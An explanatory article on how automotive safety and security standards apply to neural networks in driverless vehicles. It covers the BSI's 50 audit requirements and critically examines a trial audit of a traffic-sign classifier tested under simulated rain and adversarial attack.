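# Safety and security standards for neural networks in highly and fully automated driving (SAE Levels 4 and 5)

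## Driverless vehicles, neural networks and the older automotive standards

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving a vehicle, rather than assisting a human driver. Driverless taxis and shuttles run on such systems, which rely heavily on deep neural networks (DNNs), many-layered mathematical models whose behaviour comes from data. To make a DNN recognise stop signs, a programmer collects correctly labelled photographs instead of writing a description of a stop sign. A training procedure then adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the network until its outputs match most of the labels.

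The car industry has older standards for safety (freedom from unreasonable risk of harm through failure or insufficiency) and for security (protection against deliberate attack). These standards were written mostly for components that engineers specify, program and test piece by piece. It is unclear how far they apply to learned components, or what an authority should require where they don't apply. These questions matter most for vehicles in which no human is ready to take over.

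### Who watches the road

The usual vocabulary for driving automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, from the engineers' association SAE International. It sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, and at Level 1 a feature takes over either steering or speed. From Level 2 upwards, the levels differ in who watches the road and who is the fallback, meaning who responds when the system fails or reaches the limits of its design.

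A Level 2 feature both steers and controls speed, but it recognises only some of the objects and events on the road. The driver has to notice the rest and step in without a prompt. At Level 3 the ADS monitors the road and does all the driving. The person in the driver's seat need not supervise it, but is still the fallback and must be ready to take over. For example, when a traffic-jam feature reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over.

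At Level 4, the ADS must perform the fallback itself, bringing the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition" (a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash) without help from anyone on board. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless vehicle in a city centre has a failure, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for assistance. People can still advise the ADS remotely while it does the driving. For example, a remote assistant might see through the cameras that an object in the lane is an empty bag and tell the vehicle to proceed.

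| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | System | ADS | ADS | ADS |
| Watching the road | Driver | ADS | ADS | ADS |
| Fallback | Driver | A person, on request | ADS | ADS |
| Conditions | Limited | Limited | Limited | All that a human driver could manage |

At Level 2, a driver supervises the system and might catch errors that it fails to detect. At Level 3, the driver no longer has to supervise but must still take over when the system detects a problem and issues an alert. At Level 4, the vehicle no longer relies on a driver to take over. A DNN that misreads a sign with high confidence triggers no alert, so the human check on that kind of error is already gone at Level 3.

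The "limited" conditions in the table are the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times of day for which the manufacturer designed the feature. An ODD can be as narrow as one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The manufacturer chooses both the ODD and the level. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, describes that choice as a promise to the public about what the feature can do. J3016 is a set of definitions, so it imposes no requirements and includes no test of whether the feature can do what the manufacturer promised.

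### From camera image to steering wheel

Suppose the camera of a Level 4 shuttle photographs a junction where a branch half hides a stop sign and a cyclist is coming from the right. Engineers commonly divide what happens next into four stages. Perception turns the pixels into a list of objects and their positions, in this case the stop sign, the cyclist and the lane edges. Prediction estimates where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a manoeuvre and a path, which here means braking, stopping at the line and letting the cyclist pass. Control converts the path into commands for the steering, brakes and accelerator.

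DNNs are most established in perception. *Automated driving as an AI application area*, an overview by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), describes their main uses as image tasks such as classifying signs and detecting lanes, pedestrians and other road users. The software may process each sensor's data separately or merge camera data with laser measurements first. Some systems still use classical algorithms before and after the network, though AI is increasingly replacing them. The network's output may pass through conventional software or drive the actuators directly, and in principle a single network can handle everything from sensor input to actuator control.

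Even where a neural network is used only for perception, its errors affect the components that rely on its output. A conventional planner that receives "100 km/h limit" instead of "stop" can work exactly as its programmers intended and still drive the shuttle straight through the junction.

A little notation helps to show where such errors come from. A network is a function *f* with adjustable parameters θ. Training takes *N* images *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ and searches for values of θ that make the average loss small:

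(1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ; θ), *y*ᵢ)

*L* is a penalty that grows as the answer moves further from the label. The labelled images are the procedure's only information about stop signs, and the formula includes nothing about images outside the collection. Developers hope the network will generalise to those images, and it usually does.

### Disturbances and attacks

A natural disturbance is a change in the input that is not intended to deceive the network, such as low sun, rain, a dirty lens, a damaged sign or the branch in the example above. Robustness is how well a network keeps performing under disturbance, whether natural or caused by an attacker. Connected Automated Driving's *2025 Gaps and Recommendations* (2025), a European survey of standards in the field, illustrates this with a network that detects 90% of cars. Robustness could mean that the rate stays at 90% at any time of day, even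 if individual results change.

In an adversarial attack, also called an evasion attack, an attacker alters the input so that the network gives a wrong output. In the notation above, the attacker looks for a small change *d* such that *f*(*x* + *d*) differs from *f*(*x*), without modifying the network. The BSI gives the example of a perturbation that makes a network classify a stop sign as a 100 km/h speed limit sign. The change can be too slight for a person to see.

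Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The BSI describes an attacker who adds mislabelled pictures of signs bearing a yellow sticky note to the training data. The trained network classifies ordinary signs correctly but misclassifies signs with the note, so a test on ordinary signs is unlikely to reveal the attack. The risk grows when a developer uses data or pretrained models from outside sources.

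Model extraction means copying a network by using its outputs. An attacker feeds a traffic-sign network many images, records the outputs and trains a substitute on them. This exposes the developer's trade secret and lets the attacker test adversarial signs privately on the copy.

Some deceptions involve no mistake by the network. If someone projects a speed limit sign onto the wall of a building, a network that reports a speed limit sign has classified the picture correctly. The vehicle needs context to determine that the sign doesn't apply.

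### Standards, guidelines and regulations

A standard is a technical document that experts have agreed on, and its use is normally voluntary. Connected Automated Driving counted 341 published standards on connected and automated driving by March 2025, with another 48 in preparation. A technical guideline is a procedure that an authority recommends, while a regulation is binding law. In 2022, the BSI began a project to develop requirements and test methods for AI in vehicles, as a first step towards a technical guideline.

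The categories overlap in practice. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a cybersecurity regulation from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires approval authorities to employ staff who know automotive risk assessment. It lists three voluntary standards as examples of that knowledge, namely ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and the forerunner of ISO 21448. A manufacturer may depart from these standards, but will then have to persuade examiners who were trained in them.

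In type approval, or homologation, an authority certifies that a vehicle type meets the binding requirements before it is sold. Under Regulation 155, the manufacturer applies with a documentation package. The authority, or a technical service acting for it, checks the documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer assessed as high. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer's risk assessment is incomplete or the information is insufficient, and it can withdraw an approval later.

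In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal motor vehicle safety standards, and no federal authority approves a design before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can test vehicles afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls.

Whether rules must come first depends largely on the certification system. Under type approval, a design that no regulation provides for generally cannot be sold without an exemption, whereas under self-certification a manufacturer can go ahead where the federal standards have a gap, subject to any permits a state requires.

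### What the older standards assume

ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and the cybersecurity rules each cover different hazards of a vehicle's electronics. All three were developed around conventional engineering, in which somebody specifies the behaviour, a reviewer can compare the code with the specification, and tests can cover the inputs. A deep neural network (DNN) undermines these assumptions, more in some of the three than in others.

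ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), deals with faults. It starts from a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which gives each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A, the lowest, to D. The level determines which requirements apply. Software development follows a V-shaped process, which goes down from safety requirements through architecture to individual units of code, then up through unit verification, integration and testing. Even the programming language must have an unambiguous and comprehensible definition. This process assumes that a person can read the code and check it against a specification. A person cannot read a DNN's parameters this way, and its layers do not break down into units that each have a stated purpose. In *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving*, Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues (2022) report an earlier analysis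 which found that learned systems could satisfy a large portion of ISO 26262. Two of the open issues were that training data is inevitably incomplete and that the standard relies on techniques that suit only conventional programming languages. Wäschle and colleagues conclude that such systems cannot fully satisfy the safety standards of the time.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually shortened to SOTIF, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the system is broken. For example, the camera works and the software runs as written, but the vehicle fails to see a pedestrian against the low sun. The standard exists because ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". ISO 21448 names machine learning as an area where such hazards are especially relevant. Developers must look for the conditions that trigger them, improve or restrict the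 function, test it in known scenarios, estimate the remaining risk from unknown ones and monitor the vehicles in use. The standard allows for insufficient specifications, so it relies more heavily on tests, which are difficult because the input space is so large. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 brightness values for each of three colours, has 256³⁰⁷² possible versions, a number with more than 7,000 digits. Nearly all of them are noise, but nobody has a rule that picks out those a vehicle could meet. With ordinary code, testers can often group inputs that the program treats alike and try a few from each group. This grouping fails for neural networks because, as adversarial examples show, two images that look the same to a person may produce different outputs.

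Only statistical evidence remains. Wäschle and colleagues point out that a perfect score on a set of test signs does not establish that a network works outside that set. If a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent test images, its true error rate could still be up to about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. That bound holds only for images drawn in the same way as the test images, so it does not cover images from a snowy season or from an attacker.

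The cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers the management of cyber risk in a vehicle's electronics from concept to decommissioning. Its method is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), and it prescribes processes but no particular technology. UNECE's Regulation 155 makes comparable demands binding. It requires a certified management system, with a certificate valid for at most three years, and an exhaustive risk assessment for each vehicle type. Manufacturers must also test their countermeasures, monitor vehicles on the road and report at least once a year. The regulation lists threats such as intrusion into back-end servers, forged messages and tampered software updates, which a defender counters by guarding a channel or repairing a flaw in the code. An adversarial sticker works through the camera, which the vehicle has to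 keep open, and doesn't exploit an identifiable error in the code. The regulation can still cover such attacks, because manufacturers must also assess "any other relevant risk". However, retraining a network is not a definite repair in the way that closing an internet port is, and the developer must measure again how often the network fails.

ISO lists the software part of ISO 26262 for revision, and in 2024 it published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles. In June 2025, Connected Automated Driving found that existing AI standards still offered too little guidance specific to driving. The underdeveloped areas included methods for tracing an AI system's decisions, procedures for validating such systems in the field, and clear measures of performance under real-world uncertainty.

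## The German proposal: 50 audit requirements and the case for rules first

AIMobilityAuditPrep, the BSI's 2022 project on AI in vehicles, produced a list of 50 audit requirements. Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues (2023) presented the list in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* and argued that driverless vehicles need such rules. Of the eight people who wrote the paper, three work for the car-parts supplier ZF Friedrichshafen, three for the test house TÜV Informationstechnik (TÜVIT) and two for the BSI, which commissioned the project. They aren't neutral, since a supplier wants to know in advance what an approval authority will accept and a test house sells audits. Their interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to examine it closely.

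### The argument

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, it goes like this:

1. DNNs perform best on the perception, prediction and planning tasks of real driving, and they are the most promising route to higher levels of automation.
2. DNNs have vulnerabilities of their own, which can make a vehicle less reliable and less trustworthy.
3. The existing safety and security rules for vehicles don't address these vulnerabilities.
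4. Without accepted rules, industry, auditors and regulators have no agreed basis for auditing a DNN-based system. This limits such systems to low-risk uses and may lower users' trust.
5. Levels 4 and 5 are high-risk uses. DNNs there therefore require clear guidelines and regulations, which would secure safety, security, robustness and explainability and include defences against known vulnerabilities.

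Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. Alagarswamy and colleagues give no measurements to show that DNNs perform best, though they point out that manufacturers already use them on public roads. They document the vulnerabilities better, citing published work on adversarial attacks, data poisoning and model extraction. They also describe two problems that arise without an attacker: networks do worse on inputs unlike their training data, and it is largely unclear how networks arrive at their outputs.

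Premise 3, which is about what the rules contain, is close to true for ISO 26262. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) reports that automotive experts at a series of workshops in Sweden confirmed that the standard "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs". In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) cite an assessment in which about 40% of the standard's software safety methods did not apply to machine learning, which leaves more than half that do apply in some form. The premise fits ISO 21448 less well. Pavlitska (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, compared the standards against five weaknesses of DNNs and found that ISO 26262 covers none of them while ISO 21448 covers several. The BSI's Arndt von Twickel, who worked on the 2023 paper, used more careful wording in slides for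 a conference that June, *Towards Secure AI Systems* (2023), which describe the main automotive rules as "largely" without AI-specific features.

Premise 4 is mostly about institutions, and the part about audits has independent support. In November 2024 Britain's representative presented the Department for Transport's *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024) to WP.29, the UNECE forum that writes international vehicle regulations. Several of those regulations, including those on brakes and steering, require a functional safety assessment, but UNECE had no framework for assessing AI inside such a system, so approval authorities had to make their decisions without one.

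An audit is still possible without accepted rules. Alagarswamy and colleagues audit a traffic-sign network themselves, using three requirements that no authority had adopted. Accepted rules would make audits comparable, so that a pass from one test house means the same as a pass from another. The paper cites no evidence for its empirical claim about users' trust.

### In what sense "required"?

The BSI notes that the German Act on Autonomous Driving established the legal prerequisites for Level 4 in 2021, for defined operating areas such as shuttle routes. According to the paper, no AI-specific vehicle standard existed then. The conclusion was therefore already false in Germany if it means that the law requires AI-specific rules before anyone can use Level 4 vehicles.

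According to the abstract, the lack of standards "prevents the practical application" of these systems, but the paper's introduction cites Level 4 shuttles that were already operating in limited public areas, with Waymo as the reference. The lack of a common test could still be an obstacle for a supplier such as ZF, which has to persuade customers and authorities who did not develop the network. A company that builds the whole vehicle and runs the service can rely on its own evidence.

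The ethical reading is that nobody should expose the public to these systems until outsiders can check them against agreed requirements. This seems closest to the spirit of the paper, and the existence of such services doesn't refute it, because a company doing something doesn't make it acceptable. But this reading also rests on the premise that an audit against the guidelines would distinguish safe networks from unsafe ones, which Alagarswamy and colleagues don't defend. How plausible that premise is depends on the requirements.

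### How the project derived the requirements

The project team analysed the established safety and security standards, selected the parts relevant to AI and added wording to cover the characteristics of learned systems. They published the results as BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022). The requirements apply throughout the life cycle and cover performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation.

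Some requirements apply to the whole vehicle system and others only to the AI subsystem, because examiners evaluate components at each step of integration during type approval. A network might classify signs well on its own and still fail when the camera supplies blurred images.

Requirement 7, for example, applies to the entire system: "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error." The ISO 26262 methods that Von Twickel lists for it include fault injection, in which engineers deliberately introduce faults and watch what the system does, and error guessing, in which testers use experience to pick inputs likely to cause trouble. They also include stress tests and tests derived from field experience. These methods carry over to DNNs fairly easily because they treat the system as a box with inputs and outputs. The AI-specific addition is that the worst case can be an adversarial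 attack as well as bad weather or poor light.

Requirement 33, for the AI subsystem, took more adaptation. In conventional development, engineers may build a model of a function before writing the code. A "back-to-back" test then runs both on the same inputs, and any difference in the outputs points to an error. No engineer specifies how a DNN should process each pixel, so there is no such model to compare it with. Requirement 33 instead requires developers to explain the network's decisions and compare the explanations with what they intended. For a sign classifier, they might specify that the decision should depend on the sign's symbol, colour or shape, and then use an explainability method to see which parts of the image influenced the decision.

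This is a much weaker check than the one it replaces. Mohseni and colleagues observed in 2020 that nobody had proved such methods complete enough to provide the traceability that ISO 26262 requires. They wrote that designers mainly used explanations to improve networks and rarely to support safety assessments. An explanation can reveal that a network relies on the background of a picture, but one that reveals no problem is weaker evidence, because the method may have missed something.

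Requirement 30, which is partly new, is that the training, test and evaluation datasets must be independent of each other. If a developer films one junction and puts half of the frames into the training set and half into the test set, the two halves will be nearly identical, and a network could score well on the test by memorizing the junction. Alagarswamy and colleagues say that all frames of a scene should stay in one set and that the other sets should use different recordings.

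External monitoring may be the hardest of the five areas to satisfy at present. A monitor for conventional software can follow fixed rules, for example to detect a program crash or an exit from the ODD, but a monitor for a DNN has to predict when the network's answer is wrong. Mohseni and colleagues explain that the network's confidence score is a poor guide because DNNs can be wrong with high confidence on unfamiliar or manipulated inputs. One alternative is to run the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measure how much the answers vary. For one steering network this took 128 runs per estimate, which is a lot of computation in a moving vehicle. Mohseni and colleagues have also trained a second network to predict the errors of the first, but an auditor would then have to assess both networks.

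Alagarswamy and colleagues leave fairness and privacy to future research, but these topics may be hard to separate from safety. For example, a pedestrian detector that misses children more often than adults raises questions of both fairness and safety.

The catalogue had a predecessor in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), which assesses every software process requirement in ISO 26262 for machine learning and proposes new ones where it finds gaps. The German catalogue is broader because it also covers the system around the software and deliberate attacks. A French project worked on the same problem from 2021 to 2024. Its final report on the subject, *Tests and Audit Requirements* by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, covers performance, robustness, traceability and explainability, among other properties, so the choice of properties doesn't seem to be unique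 to Germany.

### Grades and ratings

The catalogue grades each requirement for each of the four ASILs, the risk classes of ISO 26262. The class depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and how well somebody could control it. The grades are "highly recommended" (++), "recommended" (+) and "o". Developers work out a function's ASIL, then select requirements by their grade for that class.

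Alagarswamy and colleagues explain the grade "o" as "not recommended", but in ISO 26262 it means that the standard makes no recommendation for or against a method. The difference could matter for low-risk functions, because a manufacturer who reads "not recommended" may drop a useful test. The error does not affect Requirements 7, 30 and 33, which have the grade ++ in every class.

It is also unclear how much the grading would help at Level 4. Controllability largely reflects whether a driver can still prevent the harm, and a driverless vehicle has none. Most steering or braking hazards would probably fall into the higher classes, so developers would have to apply nearly all the requirements. The grading is more useful for sorting assistance functions.

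A second set of ratings shows how much work it takes to transfer a requirement from one use to another. Applicability is how simple or complex the requirement is to apply, concretisation is the effort of making its general wording specific, and testability is how well an auditor can test the result. The procedure can be metric-based, with measurements on the network, or evidence-based, with a review of documents, code and data.

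| Requirement | Applicability | Concretisation | Testability | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7: stay within the allowed worst-case error | Complex | Major | High | Metric |
| 30: keep the datasets independent | Simple | Minor | High | Evidence |
| 33: explain the model's decisions | Complex | Minor | Medium | Metric and evidence |

Requirement 7 combines high testability with major concretisation, and a little notation shows why. Let *P*(*f*, *c*) be the performance of network *f* under condition *c*, for example the share of signs it classifies correctly in heavy rain. Let *C* be the set of conditions that count as worst cases, and *p* the lowest acceptable performance. The network passes if

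min *P*(*f*, *c*) ≥ *p*, taken over all *c* in *C*.

The test is a matter of measurement once *C* and *p* are fixed, but the requirement specifies neither, and the result depends almost entirely on them. A network could pass when *C* contains only rain and fail when it also contains an attack. Misreading one sign in ten may be tolerable in an assistant that displays signs to a driver, but hardly in an automated shuttle that relies on signs to determine whether to stop. Alagarswamy and colleagues acknowledge that the value of *p* may have to change with the ODD and the level of automation, and that domain experts must justify it. Two manufacturers could therefore both comply with Requirement 7 while meeting very different levels of safety.

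### Which properties auditors could check

A year before the paper, Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues (2022) asked how far AI systems could be audited. Their white paper, *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, grew out of a workshop that the BSI, the TÜV association and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI held in Berlin in October 2021. Three of its contributors, including von Twickel, later worked on the list of 50 audit requirements.

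The white paper introduces a "certification readiness matrix". The rows are the phases of an AI system's life cycle, and the organisation, use and physical surroundings in which it operates. The columns are security, safety, performance, robustness, interpretability and explainability, traceability, and risk management. Each cell has a score from 0 (no audit possible) to 10 (fully auditable).

To fill in the matrix, Berghoff and colleagues scored the applications from the ten workshop talks, which ranged from driving to telemedicine and biometrics, and kept the highest score for each cell. This makes the matrix rather optimistic, because one good score may come from medicine and another from biometrics, with no single system achieving both. The scores also rest on the contributors' intuition and experience. The contributors warn against giving the scores too much weight and planned to develop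 proper scoring rules within a year.

Traceability, risk management and to some extent performance did best, because auditors could largely reuse classical methods. Most of the work on security, safety, robustness and interpretability remained to be done, and these are the same four properties that setting rules first is meant to secure at Levels 4 and 5. Berghoff and colleagues thought that breakthroughs leading to full auditability were unlikely in the near future.

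In one of the talks on driving, the speaker reported that there was no generally agreed method for assessing robustness, and that worst-case definitions might be too conservative. This directly challenges the approach of Requirement 7. Another talk covered adversarial attacks, against which the known defences usually offer only limited protection. A manufacturer may therefore comply with a rule that demands mitigation strategies and still have a vulnerable network.

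A more hopeful talk described a lane-keeping system from researchers in Vienna and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its control network has only 19 neurons, and the researchers could identify each one's role in a driving decision. That suggests the opacity in Premise 2 depends partly on design. However, the control network receives its input from a conventional image-processing network, so a good deal of the perception remains hard to inspect.

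All this weakens the ethical version of the argument but doesn't refute it. If auditors can't yet measure robustness in an agreed way, a certificate of robustness could give the public more confidence than the evidence supports. One could equally conclude that driverless vehicles should be delayed until the methods exist, or agree with the speaker on robustness that agreeing on a common method would speed up development and certification. The white paper doesn't settle which is right.

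### Can rules come too early?

Critics of early rules can cite this immaturity. A binding rule has to refer to some test. If regulators choose it while the methods are still changing, manufacturers will tune their networks to pass it, and the test may stay in force long after researchers have found a better one. The trial audit in the 2023 paper may be an example. It uses an attack on digital images, although Alagarswamy and colleagues say that physical attacks on the vehicle's surroundings are the larger threat. A regulation that copied this test would have focused manufacturers on the smaller threat.

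A milder version of this objection has come up at the UN. When Britain proposed a group on AI at WP.29 in November 2024, the American representative replied that a full UN framework would be premature because the technology was still developing, and recommended going step by step. OICA, the international association of car manufacturers, opposed adding new requirements to existing general AI rules and wanted the group to harmonise those rules for vehicles. Neither explained how an early test might become frozen.

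Most of the other delegations that spoke supported the British proposal. China's representative thought it was the right time to address the topic, and the Dutch representative pointed to the cybersecurity regulation, UN Regulation 155, as a useful precedent for audits. The resulting group has moved slowly. By January 2026, it had made progress on definitions and a collection of use cases, according to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA*. Canada's representative still urged the experts not to regard regulation as mature enough.

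The BSI has a partial answer to the objection. When its project with ZF began, the department head Silke Bargstädt-Franke said that testing standards for this technology "cannot be developed on paper", as Hammerschmidt reported in *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars*. The plan was to draft requirements, try them out on real systems and only then turn them into a guideline. According to the trade site B2B Cyber Security, a follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was to run until September 2024 and develop concrete test criteria. Von Twickel planned for it to include industry-grade systems and a check on how well current defences work. "Rules first" is therefore a slightly misleading label for the BSI's approach, since it was supposed to develop its rules through practice.

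In January 2025 the BSI submitted a technical guideline to UNECE's working party on automated vehicles, under the title *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements in Automotive*. A guideline on how to derive and evaluate requirements is less likely than a fixed list of tests to lock in one method, because developers can replace a test when a better one appears. A rule that leaves more open will last longer, but an authority can infer less from a manufacturer's compliance with it, which is also the drawback of Requirement 7.

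In 2026 the BSI moved further toward general requirements with A5, a draft audit framework for trustworthy AI. In *BSI Publishes New Audit Framework for Trustworthy AI*, the security consultancy usd describes A5's first published criteria as a baseline independent of technology and application. Such a baseline can't specify how often a driverless vehicle may misread a stop sign, so regulators or manufacturers still have to set that limit.

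## A trial audit of a traffic-sign network

Alagarswamy and colleagues tried three of their 50 requirements on a small network that classifies traffic signs. The network failed Requirement 7, which limits worst-case errors, but passed Requirement 30 on independent datasets and Requirement 33 on explanations. They built the network themselves and offer the audit as a demonstration, so the verdicts don't affect any real product. The details show how much an auditor has to decide before judging whether a network meets a general requirement.

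### Why traffic signs

The team began with ten common uses of AI in driving and rated each on five points: how relevant it was to safety, how complex it would be to audit, how easily someone could attack its AI component, how many resources it would take to build an example, and how far the results would apply to other uses. They dropped route planning, driver monitoring and the prediction of other road users' behaviour, mainly because they considered direct attacks on the AI in these uses unrealistic. They also dropped collision avoidance, lane changing, adaptive cruise control and map-based localisation, which typically need larger models and have fewer public datasets.

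That left lane keeping, road user detection and the traffic sign assistant. The first two have high safety relevance. The assistant has low safety relevance because it only shows signs to the driver and doesn't change the car's speed. Alagarswamy and colleagues chose it anyway because it was the simplest and cheapest to build, so they could try more requirements with the same resources. The BSI also had some experience with traffic signs from a 2020 case study on testing reliability under different environmental conditions.

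This is a sensible choice for a first attempt. However, the paper is about the needs of Levels 4 and 5, and the trial tested a feature for cars with a driver, who can look at the sign and ignore the display. The trial can show whether auditors are able to apply the requirements, but it provides much less evidence about whether the requirements are strict enough for a vehicle without a driver.

### The network and the three steps

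A complete traffic sign assistant has a detector, which finds signs in the camera picture and draws a box around each, and a classifier, which decides what kind of sign is in each box. Alagarswamy and colleagues built only the classifier. They trained ResNet-18, a popular 18-layer image network, on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB).

Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012, *Man vs. Computer*) made this dataset by cutting 51,840 pictures of signs in 43 classes out of about ten hours of daytime video, which they recorded while driving around Germany in March, October and November 2010. The benchmark was nearly solved from the start. In a 2011 competition, the best entry, a committee of neural networks, classified 99.46% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 99.22% for the best human participant. Even a simple linear classifier reached 95.68%.

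Alagarswamy and colleagues didn't augment their training data with altered copies of the pictures. Both neural-network teams that Stallkamp and colleagues describe did, shifting, rotating and rescaling the pictures at random. Training only on the original pictures does little to prepare a network for disturbed ones, so the poor results of Alagarswamy and colleagues' network under disturbance aren't surprising.

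The auditors needed a risk class to select requirements. The assistant can't control the vehicle, but they reasoned that a system that adjusts speed within a certain range might use its output, and that an authority might then assign it ASIL A, the lowest class. They therefore picked requirements graded "highly recommended" for ASIL A.

The auditor then assesses each requirement in three steps. The first is to choose any parameters that the requirement leaves open and justify the choice. The second is to describe the test procedure. The third is to compare the findings with the requirement and give a verdict of pass or fail.

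| Requirement | What the auditors examined | Needed for a pass | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Accuracy in simulated heavy rain | More than 90% | About 79% | Fail |
| 7 | Accuracy under an adversarial attack | More than 90% | About 21% | Fail |
| 30 | Documents, code and contents of the datasets | Independent datasets | Three disjoint sets | Pass |
| 33 | Heat maps for 60 pictures per class | Decision depends on figure, colour or shape | Highlights at the centre | Pass |

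### Requirement 7 in the rain

The auditors used an image-processing library to draw artificial rain over GTSRB pictures. On 2,580 of these, the network's accuracy was about 79%, which is 11 percentage points short of the pass mark. Could that be bad luck in the choice of pictures? The standard error of the result is

√(0.79 × 0.21 / 2,580) ≈ 0.008,

or 0.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 77.4% to 80.6%, far below 90%.

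That calculation treats the pictures as independent, which they probably aren't. GTSRB contains 30 pictures of each physical sign, taken as the car drove towards it, and a network that misreads one of them is more likely to misread the others. The number 2,580 is 43 times 60, which suggests that the auditors used 60 pictures per class, so the sample could contain as few as 86 different signs. In the most pessimistic case, the network reads all 30 pictures of a sign correctly or misreads them all, and the sample is equivalent to 86 independent observations. The standard error is then 4.4 points and the interval runs from about 70% to 88%. Even this interval excludes 90%, so chance doesn't explain the fail.

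The fail is harder to interpret, because Alagarswamy and colleagues don't report the network's accuracy on the same pictures without rain. If it was above 95%, as it is for the other classifiers on this benchmark, the rain multiplied the errors at least fourfold. If it was 85%, rain is a minor part of the problem and the network was badly trained.

The pass mark is also hard to defend. The auditors chose 90% because heavy rain is common in Germany and they thought this accuracy would still make the assistant reliable enough. They offer it only as an example, but a Level 4 shuttle that just met it would misread about one in ten signs in the rain.

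Accuracy per sign can differ from accuracy per picture, because a moving car gets many pictures of each sign and can combine the answers. Suppose that it takes a majority vote over 30 pictures, and that each answer has a 79% chance of being right, independently of the others. The vote would then be wrong for about one sign in 2,500. But if the network misreads the same signs in every picture, voting doesn't help and the car still misreads 21% of signs. The truth is probably between these two cases. Stallkamp and colleagues found that a single overexposed right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the best entry's errors, although the networks still got about half of the pictures of that sign right. An auditor could find out how much voting would help by counting errors per sign as well as per picture.

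Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, although reading 30 km/h as 80 km/h outside a school is much worse than reading 100 km/h as 120 km/h. In the 2011 competition, classifiers mostly confused signs within the same group, such as one speed limit with another.

Measuring how well people do would make the pass mark less arbitrary. Stallkamp and colleagues had 32 people classify parts of the test set, and their average accuracy was 98.84%. Nobody seems to have repeated this with the audit's artificial rain. If people also scored 79%, the pictures may have been unreadable, and a fail would be weak evidence against the network. The evidence would be much stronger if people scored 97%.

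Alagarswamy and colleagues say that experts would have to judge whether the strength and structure of the simulated raindrops are representative. The strength matters most, because an auditor can make nearly any network fail by increasing it. Real rain also puts water on the windscreen, spray in the air and reflections on the sign, and streaks drawn over a small cropped picture may not reproduce these well. The procedure allows pictures taken in real rain, which would avoid the problem, but someone has to collect enough of them for all 43 classes.

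Another mismatch is that Requirement 7 applies to the entire system, while the auditors tested only a classifier that receives signs already cut out of the picture. In heavy rain, a detector might miss some signs completely, and the test doesn't count those. Other parts of a vehicle, such as a map with stored speed limits, could also make up for the classifier's errors. A complete system could therefore perform better or worse than 79%.

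### Requirement 7 under attack

As an alternative worst case, the auditors used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard adversarial attack. The attacker works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's loss *L*, moves all the pixels a little in the direction that increases it, and repeats this many times. In the notation for networks with input *x*, label *y* and parameters θ, each step is

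*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*f*(*x*ₜ; θ), *y*)) ).

The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives the direction of the step, α is its size, and Π pulls the picture back if it moves beyond a fixed limit on its distance from the original. With a limit of 0.3, the network's accuracy fell to about 21%.

Alagarswamy and colleagues don't specify how they measured the budget of 0.3, so a second auditor couldn't be sure of repeating the test. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1. If 0.3 is the limit for each pixel, which is the more common convention for PGD, the attacker may shift every pixel by up to 76 of the usual 255 brightness steps, and a person would easily notice. If 0.3 instead limits the square root of the summed squared changes over the whole picture, the typical change in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is about 1.4 steps, which is practically invisible.

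Tests of this kind can also prove that a network is vulnerable but not that it is secure, since an attack may fail only because the attacker wasn't good enough. The network's accuracy against all attacks within the budget is therefore at most 21%, and it could be lower because a better attack might find errors that this one missed. That result is enough to fail the network. A score of 95% would have met the criterion, but it would have been rather weak evidence of security.

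### Requirement 30 and photographs of the same sign

For Requirement 30, the auditors reviewed the dataset documentation and the code, and found that the developers had split the data into three disjoint sets before training. The auditors judged the sets to be independent and gave a pass. Disjoint sets have no pictures in common, but they aren't necessarily independent, as the structure of GTSRB shows.

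If a developer randomly assigned a quarter of the pictures to the test set and the rest to the training set, the sets would be disjoint. But for each test picture, about 22 of the other 29 pictures of the same sign would, on average, be in the training set. The network could then do well on the test by memorizing individual signs, as it could with frames from one filmed junction.

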